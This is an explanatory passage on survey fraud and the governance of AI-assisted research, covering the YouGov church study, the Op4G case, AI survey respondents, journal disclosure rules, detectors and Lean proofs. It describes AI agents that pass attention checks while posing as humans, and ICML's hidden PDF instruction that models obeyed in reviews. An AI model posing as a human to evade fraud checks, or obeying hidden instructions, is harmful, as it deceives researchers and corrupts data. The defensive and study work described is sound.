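YouGov has not published the share of fake respondents. Its *Conclusions of investigation into 2024 Bible Society study* says only that the fraud made "a few points difference to the key result". If the true share of churchgoers had stayed at 8% and every fake respondent claimed to go to church, a sample with 4.3% fakes would have been enough to produce 12%.

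The survey's quotas made the fraud worse. YouGov had set them for combinations of age and ethnicity so that it could study young people from ethnic minorities, who are the most likely to attend new evangelical churches. Panels have few genuine members of these groups, and fraudsters claim to belong to them because they expect more invitations and rewards. If a quota calls for 100 people and only 70 genuine ones reply, fake respondents can fill the other 30 places, so the fraud was concentrated in the group that made the headlines.

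YouGov also admitted that it had not properly applied some of its anti-fraud measures in 2024. When the findings first attracted attention, its researchers rechecked the data and found nothing wrong. According to Research Live's *YouGov church attendance report withdrawn due to fraudulent responses*, the company looked again after outside scrutiny, including by the Pew Research Center. Shortly before Christmas 2025, the British research institute NatCen had posted its own evidence that church attendance was below its pre-pandemic level, according to its *No revival in sight*.

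The Bible Society had acted as a careful client should. In The Tablet's *Bible Society pulls flawed ‘Quiet Revival’ report*, the society explains that it had no access to YouGov's fraud-detection systems and had to rely on the company's repeated assurances. In 2024 YouGov could have listed its anti-fraud measures in good faith, satisfied AAPOR's rule on data quality and still been wrong. The episode suggests that pollsters should publish how many respondents each check removed, because a check that removed nobody might not have been switched on.

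YouGov took full responsibility, apologised and promised to repeat the survey. It says under 1% of its British panellists now fail its tests, but outsiders can't run those tests.

### Bots, or people paid to pretend

YouGov did not say that its fraudsters were AI, and researchers disagree about how many bogus respondents are AI. The alarm began when Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, reported in 2025 that an AI respondent had passed 99.8% of standard attention checks, the trick questions that pollsters use to catch careless or automated answers. According to DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025), Westwood concluded that researchers can no longer assume a coherent answer came from a human.

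That showed what is possible but didn't measure how often it happens. *Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) makes this point and distinguishes people who use AI to help write their answers, people who hand a survey link to an AI agent, and agents that hold their own panel accounts. Agents with their own accounts would have to build a believable history on a platform that watches its members over time, which Westwood had not tested. The critics also complained that Westwood had withheld the code, so nobody could check the result. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected the reply, and two of the five critics have worked for or advised Prolific, a company that supplies survey participants.

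Prolific also paid for a study of AI-generated survey responses. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that the study found text a human probably hadn't written in fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, compared with about 16% of 400 responses from Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small paid tasks. Westwood objected that Prolific had a financial stake in the result and would not let outsiders use its detection tool.

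The best estimate comes from academics who tested their own tests on people they had met. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, ran the same survey in person and on seven platforms, and counted how many respondents failed at least one of five AI checks:

| Source | Respondents | Failed a check |
|---|---|---|
| People surveyed in person | 211 | 2.4% |
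| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 19.6% |
| CloudResearch Standard/MTurk | 100 | 41.0% |

Since 2.4% of real people also failed, the share of AI on each platform is probably a little lower than its failure rate in the table. If the checks caught every agent, MTurk's 41.0% failure rate would mean that about 39.5% of its respondents were AI, and Prolific's 6.0% would mean about 3.7%. The difference between Prolific and the in-person group could be due to chance. Some human panellists may also have failed by looking up answers or pasting text, which people sitting opposite a researcher are unlikely to do.

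People on MTurk seemed much more tolerant of using AI to fill in surveys than people surveyed in person, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after Zhang and colleagues removed suspect responses.

Zhang and colleagues found that an AI agent whose designer knew all the tests in advance was never caught, although it cost $6.23 per survey to run and would have earned only $1. AAPOR's disclosure rule requires pollsters to describe their checks for bots, and those descriptions could help fraudsters evade the checks. The researchers recommend changing the tests regularly, which would let pollsters publish the old ones safely.

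Many fake survey respondents are human. Jaffe and colleagues interviewed participants over video when their answers looked automated, and all of them were people. Some had claimed to live in the United States but called an aubergine a "brinjal", the Indian English word for it. In *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, from the Association for Psychological Science, the researcher Litman describes a global trade in survey fraud, in which people buy and sell MTurk accounts.

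Real participants can also submit answers written by AI. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question. This doesn't prove that they used AI, but it is a strong hint. AAPOR's definitions don't cover this case well, because a human participant may be submitting an opinion that AI generated.

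### A decade of faked answers

The most serious known survey fraud did not require AI. In April 2025 American prosecutors charged eight people in a case involving two market research companies, Op4G and Slice. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Plea Agreement* (2025), executives at Op4G agreed in about 2014 to fabricate survey data, and recruited employees, friends and relatives to answer the same surveys repeatedly. They called these people "ants" and referred to mixing their answers with real ones as "scrambling the eggs". Faked answers helped generate about 90% of the companies' revenue over the last six years, and clients paid or owed more than $10 million for tainted work.

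Clients had safeguards, such as rejecting surveys that people finished too quickly. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Eight Defendants Indicted in International Conspiracy to Bill $10 Million* alleges that the defendants told their survey takers how to evade these checks. Three defendants had pleaded guilty by March 2026, according to the office's *Third Man Pleads Guilty*, and Frank Nappo, a former senior leader at both companies, pleaded guilty in August. WZID's *Rye man pleads guilty in multi-million dollar fraud scheme* (2026) reports at least 64 victims, including Google and Seattle Children's Hospital.

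Kristen Tripphahn, who joined Op4G as chief operating officer in February 2022, exposed the fraud. She discovered it six months after she joined, about eight years after it began, according to Retraction Watch's *Decade-long fraud by market survey firm a ‘gut punch’ for researchers* (2026). The psychologist David Victorson, who had bought data from Op4G for a federally funded study of mindfulness, asked the FBI how much of it was fake and learned that nobody could tell. His team collected all the data again, and the main findings held, with slightly different numbers. Another team had a paper on young adults with cancer retracted in June 2026, although the team could not establish that its data were fraudulent.

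The Insights Association suspended Slice and a third company, SNWare, after the charges became public. Op4G had never been a member. *Eight Charged in US Court with $10m Survey Fraud* (Daily Research News Online, 2025) reports that the association called the case "an isolated incident" and advised firms to know their partners and ask them tough questions. The "isolated incident" claim is hard to support after the German and Japanese scandals. Victorson knew two of the men who later pleaded guilty. One lived in the same town, and the other used to visit socially. Tough questions are a weak safeguard, because a supplier that invents interviews will also invent answers.

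### Members, complaints and penalties

Two of the companies accused in the Op4G case belonged to the trade's own association, so membership did little to separate honest sellers from dishonest ones. AAPOR's code doesn't bind a company such as Aaru, even if some of its staff are members, and a technology company that sells predictions may not think of itself as doing survey research. Reserving the word "poll" could even help such companies avoid the code, because one that calls its product a simulation has a good argument that the code doesn't apply.

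Disclosures about AI are also unusually hard to verify. A client can check whether a simulation is accurate only by paying for a real survey on at least some of the same questions, which is the expense the simulation was meant to avoid. Checking whether interviews were real requires access to the supplier's records or permission to contact participants again. AAPOR's Transparency Initiative audits would catch a missing statement about AI but not a false one. A panel company's own bot checks would not prevent it from selling simulated answers as human ones.

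Hardly anyone is in a position to complain about AI-generated survey data. Many complaints to the MRS are about incentives, but simulated respondents aren't owed any. Real people who submit bogus responses do want their payment, but they have good reason to stay quiet about how they earned it. That leaves insiders such as Tripphahn, and researchers with better data of their own who notice that a result looks wrong, as Pew and NatCen did with the churchgoers.

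AAPOR members have promised that, if formally investigated, they will provide enough detail for a fellow researcher to evaluate the study, but they can't provide information they never had. A pollster who truthfully reported that a supplier's use of AI was "unknown" would have followed the code, and the supplier, who does know, might have no obligation to AAPOR.

The Insights Association could only suspend its members, and did so after prosecutors had charged them. The criminal penalties were far harsher. One defendant agreed to be jointly liable for at least $9.5 million in restitution, and the maximum sentence is 20 years in prison. Restitution alone is a weak deterrent. If a company takes $10 million and has a 50% chance of having to give back $9.5 million, it can expect to keep $5.25 million, so deterrence depends mostly on the threat of prison. Prosecutors also had emails that described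 the scheme, and they will not find such emails when bots get into a pollster's data by accident.

Mislabelling a simulation isn't a crime unless it deceives a buyer, and Heartland Forward knew what it was buying. A censure from AAPOR would probably not worry a think tank that campaigns on maternal health. The think tank would care more if news organisations refused to report simulated results as polls, because it publishes them to get coverage. Journalists can apply such a rule by asking every sponsor how many people answered the questions.

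## Governing AI-assisted findings

AI use is harder to expose with a single question in a scientific paper than in a simulated poll, because AI can help with almost every step of research. An AI-assisted finding is a research result in which AI did part of the analysis, writing, proof or review. Such findings are now normal. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (Cokyasar, 2026) cites an August 2025 survey of 2,430 researchers in which 84% said they used AI tools in their work, up from 57% a year earlier. Few journals therefore try to ban AI. Most of their rules cover what authors must disclose and who is responsible for mistakes.

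### The common rules

Within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, some researchers had listed it as a co-author. Editors objected that software can't take responsibility for a paper. In 2023 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which had pushed doctors to register their trials, and the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) ruled that an AI system can't be an author and that researchers must declare their use of one. Under these rules, the human authors are responsible for everything in the paper, including errors the AI introduced.

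Most journals adopted these rules quickly. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, collected the policies of 5,114 leading journals. In January 2025, 3,556 of them required authors to disclose AI use, 27 banned AI use, two allowed it without disclosure, and 1,529 had no policy. By October, nearly 800 more required disclosure, bringing the share to about 85%. According to *Artificial intelligence policies in neurology journals*, all 97 neurology journals with AI rules do not accept AI as an author, and 96 require disclosure.

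Journals agree much less about which uses of AI should be disclosed. Many researchers would not think of declaring a grammar check, but would expect a colleague to declare that AI had invented the hypothesis. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, examined 65 leading computer science conferences, which in that field matter as much as journals. Only 35 had disclosure rules, and 29 of those borrowed closely from the policies of four professional societies. The societies have made only minor changes to these policies since 2023, although AI tools have changed enormously. None of the four policies specifies what details a disclosure should contain.

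Some editors now ask for much more. *Generative AI in Publishing* (2026), an account of an editors' panel, describes rules that require authors to report the tool, its version and developer, the date, the purpose and the parts of the paper it affected. These rules may be too demanding for ordinary work. One audience member had consulted many AI models in about a hundred exchanges while developing a mathematical model, and could no longer tell which system had contributed what.

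### How often authors disclose

He and Bu tried to measure whether the rules work. Nobody can reliably tell whether AI helped to write one particular abstract, but it is easier to estimate the share of AI text in thousands of them, because language models overuse certain words. Suppose "pivotal" makes up 1 in every 1,000 adjectives in human abstracts and 21 in every 1,000 in AI-written ones. If it makes up 5 in every 1,000 in this year's abstracts, the mixture that fits is 20% AI text and 80% human:

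0.2 × 21 + 0.8 × 1 = 5.

He and Bu estimated AI use in 5.2 million papers published between January 2021 and June 2025. They used the counts of all the adjectives at once to find the most likely mixture of human and AI-generated text. Estimated AI use rose steeply from 2023, at about the same rate in journals with an AI policy as in journals without one.

He and Bu's title treats the journals' AI policies as a failure, which is a little unfair. Almost all the policies allow AI as long as authors disclose it, so there was no reason to expect them to reduce its use. He and Bu also didn't know when each journal had adopted its policy, and some policies may have been too recent to affect the papers they studied.

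Of 75,172 full papers published since 2023, only 76 (0.1%) disclosed that AI had helped with the writing. Two-thirds of those 76 appeared in journals with AI policies. Since 70% of the journals had such a policy, this is about what one would expect if the policies made no difference.

The 0.1% understates compliance because its denominator includes authors who never used AI. A better figure from He and Bu is that, in early 2025, about one in 40 papers with signs of AI use disclosed it, or 2.5%. Even that is probably too low, because the method can't distinguish a sentence AI polished from one it invented, and some of the authors wrote for journals that didn't require disclosure. The sample also leaned towards open-access papers, since those were the ones He and Bu could download.

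Cokyasar studied AI disclosure in a random sample of 12,866 engineering journal articles, including ones behind a subscription, weighted to represent 1.8 million. No article published before 2023 disclosed AI writing help. The share was 1.1% in 2024 and 3.7% in 2025. Elsevier, which asks authors for a separate declaration about AI, published 79 of the 98 articles with a disclosure in 2025. Its rate was 7.0%, against 2.2% at MDPI, 1.4% at Wiley and zero at the American Chemical Society. This is probably because Elsevier asks more directly, since engineers who publish there are unlikely to be so much more honest than the rest.

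The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) asks every author who submits a paper whether they used AI, and the answers are the closest thing to a true compliance rate. *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (Price, 2025) reports that an AI detector run on manuscripts sent to AACR journals found probable AI text in 23% of the abstracts submitted in 2024. Fewer than a quarter of authors disclosed using AI, although disclosure was mandatory. In the first half of 2025, the detector flagged 36% of 7,177 manuscripts, while authors disclosed AI use in 9% of all submissions. Even if every paper with a disclosure was among those flagged, three-quarters of the flagged papers were submitted without one.

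Computer science has the highest disclosure rates. The ICLR conference told authors in a blog post that it would reject papers that used AI extensively without disclosing it. Mohapatra and Pruthi found a disclosure in 64% of the 19,525 papers submitted to its 2026 meeting.

| Papers | How authors were asked | Share with a disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Full texts from many fields, 2023 to mid-2025 | Usually through a journal's written instructions | 0.1% |
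| Engineering articles, 2025 | Varies; Elsevier wants a separate declaration | 3.7% |
| AACR submissions, first half of 2025 | Mandatory question at submission | 9% |
| Papers accepted by EMNLP, a language-technology conference, 2025 | Checklist or main text | 40% |
| ICLR submissions, 2026 | Separate section encouraged; possible rejection | 64% |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because computer scientists probably use AI more than other researchers and have less reason to be embarrassed about it. But their order fits the evidence on data sharing and trial registration, where scientists complied more when a journal asked before publication and could still refuse the paper.

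A high disclosure rate can also mean very little. Mohapatra and Pruthi found the same disclosure, word for word, in 95 unrelated ICLR submissions, and a detector classified it as AI-written. In it, the submitting authors stated that they had used AI only to polish the language and that they took full responsibility.

The content of disclosures is a bigger problem. Mohapatra and Pruthi asked 109 computer scientists to rate how necessary it was to disclose various uses of AI, on a scale from 1 to 5. Generating synthetic data scored 4.02 and proposing hypotheses 3.54, while editing a paper for readability scored below 2.5. Yet 96.5% of the ICLR disclosures mentioned editing and only 2.1% mentioned synthetic data. Perhaps few authors used AI to generate data, or perhaps they disclose the uses that are unlikely to draw objections.

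Undisclosed AI use can harm a finding most during analysis. Glickman, a speaker on the editors' panel, pointed out that a researcher who tries several models and keeps the best-looking output has the same problem as a doctor who picks a trial's main outcome after seeing the results. With AI, trying another analysis takes almost no effort. A disclosure that names the model but omits, say, nineteen discarded analyses would satisfy most journals but still mislead readers.

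### What an AI detector can prove

If authors won't disclose their use of AI, editors may be tempted to run a detector on every paper. How far they can trust the results depends on how common undeclared use is. Suppose a publisher receives 10,000 papers, and its detector catches 80% of those with undeclared AI use but also flags 1% of the rest.

| | 20% used AI undeclared | 2% used AI undeclared |
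|---|---|---|
| Guilty papers | 2,000 | 200 |
| Guilty papers flagged | 1,600 | 160 |
| Innocent papers | 8,000 | 9,800 |
| Innocent papers flagged | 80 | 98 |
| **Share of flagged papers that are innocent** | **80 / 1,680 = 5%** | **98 / 258 = 38%** |

The detector performs equally well in both columns. When undeclared AI is rare, however, there are so many papers without it that a 1% false-alarm rate produces 98 false accusations alongside 160 true ones. If a publisher rejected every flagged paper, about one rejection in 20 would be wrong in a field where undeclared AI is common, and more than one in three where it is rare. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would lower the share of wrong rejections in the second case from 38% to about 6%, so the false-alarm rate matters far more there than the share of undeclared AI the detector catches.

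Detectors may also make more errors with some writers than with others. Cokyasar cites research showing that they misjudge people who write in a second language. These writers have the strongest reason to use AI to polish their prose, which most journals allow.

NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, has already rejected papers on a detector's evidence. In 2026 it had Pangram, which makes the cancer association's detector, scan submissions to its track for position papers, which argue for a point of view. NeurIPS announced that it would reject 178 of them (18.4%) outright and ask for evidence of substantial human work on another 123 (12.7%).

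Those percentages imply about 970 submissions. If the detector wrongly flagged 1% of human-written papers, at most ten innocent authors would have been accused. That is tolerable if they can defend themselves. The organisers did test the detector for false alarms first, but they gave only authors in the 123 less certain cases a chance to produce evidence. An innocent author among the 178 needed a hearing more, because those were the papers flagged with the most certainty.

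### Invented references at NeurIPS

An invented reference is much better evidence of AI use than a suspicious style. Language models sometimes cite papers that don't exist, and anyone with a search engine can check for this without guessing who wrote the sentence.

In January 2026, GPTZero, a Canadian company that sells AI-detection software, reported that it had scanned 4,841 papers accepted for NeurIPS 2025 and confirmed at least 100 invented references (Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*). The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* puts the number of affected papers at 51, and Fortune (2026) puts it at 53, or about 1% of those scanned in either case. Some references were entirely made up, while others combined the titles and authors of several real papers.

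At least three reviewers had read each paper, but it isn't surprising that they missed the bad references. If each paper cited 40 works, the reviewers would have had to look up more than 190,000 references to find 100 bad ones. GPTZero had a commercial interest in finding many bad references, but its claims were easy to check.

The organisers replied that they had told reviewers to look out for invented references, and that a wrong reference doesn't necessarily invalidate the rest of a paper. They announced no penalty, so there was nothing to appeal against. They are right that an experiment can be sound even if a chatbot wrote the bibliography. But an author who cites a paper that doesn't exist can't have read it, which is a good reason to look harder at the parts that are difficult to check. The conference could also run such software itself before accepting papers, while it can still reject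 them.

### ICML's trap for reviewers

Another AI conference, ICML, caught reviewers rather than authors breaking its rules on AI. Researchers disagree about whether reviewers should use AI, partly because some authors don't want anyone to feed their unpublished work into a chatbot. ICML therefore set two policies for its 2026 meeting. Policy A banned AI in reviewing, while Policy B let reviewers use it to understand a paper and polish their text. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik et al., 2026) reports that nobody who strongly preferred Policy B had to work under Policy A. The people bound by the ban had agreed to it, so ICML avoided the argument that AAPOR's censures of non-members had caused.

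For each submitted paper, the organisers then picked two phrases at random from a dictionary of 170,000. They hid an instruction in the PDF, which a person would not see but an AI model would read, to include both phrases in the review. Any given pair had less than a one in ten billion chance of being picked, so if both appeared in a review, the reviewer had almost certainly given the paper to a model and pasted in the reply.

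The trap caught 795 reviews by 506 reviewers, about 1% of all reviews. A person checked each one, in case the reviewer had spotted the hidden text and was reporting it. ICML deleted all 795. It removed 51 reviewers from the pool because more than half of their reviews were AI-written.

The more severe penalty was losing a paper. ICML, like other large conferences, expects authors to supply reviewers, and it rejected every paper whose designated reviewer had broken the rule. It rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because of violations by 398 reviewers. Their co-authors lost the papers too, including any who had followed every rule. The other 108 reviewers had no such paper, so they avoided this penalty. Agarwal and colleagues describe no appeals process, though they thank the reviewers who wrote to accept responsibility.

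Punishing the co-authors was harsh, and letting them appeal would have been fairer. But the organisers calculated only a one-in-10,000 chance that they had wrongly flagged even one review. If every review the conference received had been written by a human, a detector with a 1% false-positive rate would have wrongly flagged roughly 800 of them, about as many as the trap correctly flagged.

The method also missed many cases. In tests, most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time, but not always, and a reviewer could defeat it by rewording the reply. The method was also publicly known for almost the whole review period. The organisers say it may have caught only the most careless reviewers, so 1% is a minimum. The method will probably catch fewer people each time a conference repeats it.

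### arXiv's one-year ban

arXiv is a free website where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before peer review, and in several fields a researcher who can't post there is hard to notice. Volunteers check that submissions are real research but don't review them. In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced a penalty for authors who post AI output without checking it. 404 Media quotes the announcement. If a paper contains "incontrovertible evidence" of unchecked output, its authors lose access for a year, and afterwards a reputable journal or conference must accept their papers before they can post them. Examples include invented references and leftover remarks from the chatbot, such as a note telling the author to fill in the real numbers.

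The penalty applied an old rule, since arXiv already held each author responsible for a paper's whole content. FlowingData (2026), a statistics blog, complained that Dietterich had posted the details on the social network X instead of on arXiv's own site. That criticism is fair, because the penalty can damage a career.

The procedure is more careful than the announcement suggested. arXiv's software flags suspect papers, and readers can report papers it has missed. According to Particle.news, a moderator must then document the problem, the section's chair must confirm it, and authors can appeal. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) that authors can ask for reinstatement after their suspension. Only some must produce peer-reviewed work first, and the restriction usually ends after three such papers.

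Under arXiv's policy, co-authors share the penalty only if they agreed to be listed. For a physics collaboration with thousands of members, arXiv leaves the main punishment to the collaboration. This is better than ICML's arrangement because it is meant to find the person responsible.

arXiv has used the penalty, but reports don't show how often. 澎湃新闻 (2026), a Chinese news outlet relaying the journal *Nature*, writes that it banned a group of authors in May over invented references, without giving a number. Research-integrity experts welcomed the rule but doubted that anyone could police it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026).

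The volume of papers supports their doubts. Gault (2026) reports that arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Nearly 300 volunteers handle about 1,000 papers a day, and almost 4,000 were waiting in October. Many of the new papers don't break the rule. They contain real references and results, but are thin or are one of several articles cut from a single study.

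From 1 October arXiv therefore limited each researcher to two submissions a month. The limit is crude, but it takes no time to apply, unlike a judgement of quality. It also delays good papers, as Sigurðsson admits, and Victor Galitski of the University of Maryland pointed out that co-authors can take turns to submit. arXiv received about 42,000 new papers in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The limit brought no immediate relief, though one month is too short to judge it.

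These methods all depend on users being careless. Models invent fewer references as they improve, and an author can have a second model check the bibliography. Sigurðsson says detection tools therefore have a short useful life, and that testing each new one takes more work than inventing it.

### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, an editor can sometimes ignore who or what wrote a paper. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem in theoretical computer science. The proof has a consequence for splitting a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. A method from the 1990s guarantees about 88% of the best possible result, and the proof implies that guaranteeing even slightly more is as hard as solving a huge class of problems that computer scientists think have no fast solution. Scott Aaronson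 reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that the release included a version for Lean, a program that checks proofs.

Lean is a program that checks proofs. The author writes the theorem and every step of the proof in a formal language, and Lean accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules. A small core of the program does the checking, so users have to trust that core but not the author, even if the author is dishonest or is a language model.

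Human referees can't check long proofs as reliably as proof-checking programs can. If a proof has 10,000 steps and its author gets each one right 99.99% of the time, the chance that all are right is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, and a tired referee may miss an error. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof, partly by computer calculation, of the densest way to stack equal spheres. Twelve referees spent years on it and reported that they were 99% certain it was correct. Hales then led a project to rewrite the proof in a form that programs could check. The project finished in 2014 and confirmed the proof.

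Anyone who doubts a machine-checked proof can rerun the checking program, which rejects false proofs. Unlike enforcement of a professional code, this does not depend on someone filing a complaint or on a committee of colleagues who could be sued or influenced by interested parties.

### What the checking leaves open

Lean confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the paper claims. Leaving out one condition can make a hard problem trivial. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, would be easy to prove if the formal statement didn't require the two numbers to be prime.

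Lean's conventions can cause subtler errors. Its counting numbers have no negatives, so it evaluates 2 − 3 as 0, and a formula that is true in a textbook may mean something different in Lean. An author can also mark a missing step with the word "sorry", and Lean will continue with a warning. Lean can list every assumption behind a theorem, but somebody has to read the list. Checking the statement, definitions and assumptions is still far less work than refereeing the proof, because the statement and its definitions may fill a few pages when the proof fills hundreds.

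Lean also doesn't check who deserves credit for a proof. A model may have taken the central idea from a paper in its training data, and the proof would pass even if nobody cited that paper. The rule against AI authors rests mainly on the need for someone to answer for errors, and a machine-checked proof weakens that reason. But universities hire and promote people for finding proofs, so they still need to know who found one. Albert, another speaker on the editors' panel, argued that when AI helps with intellectual work such as developing a proof, authors should separate its contribution from their own. No program can check whether they did so honestly. Mathematicians therefore still need disclosure rules, but only to assign credit, since Lean can check whether the proof is correct.

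### Why experiments have no equivalent

A formal proof contains everything needed to check it, but an empirical paper, such as a study of mice or voters, depends on events that no file can prove happened.

Software can check part of an AI-assisted paper by looking up the references, rerunning the analysis code and testing whether the reported statistics agree with each other. It takes a program seconds to find errors like the misreported results discovered in psychology papers. Journals could require these checks for every paper, whether or not AI was involved, so they wouldn't have to rely on researchers to disclose its use.

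None of this would have stopped Dong-Pyou Han, who doctored rabbit blood to fake a vaccine result. He tampered with the blood before anyone measured it, so his measurements were accurate and rerunning the analysis would have confirmed the result. A laboratory instrument that stamped each reading with a code, so that nobody could alter it later, would not have exposed the fraud either.

Survey data have the same weakness. A program can confirm that 60% of the rows in a file contain the answer "yes", but not that a person gave any of those answers. That is why David Victorson's team had to repeat its survey after the Op4G fraud. AI makes this problem worse because it can now produce a convincing data file in minutes, while an honest experiment takes as long as before.
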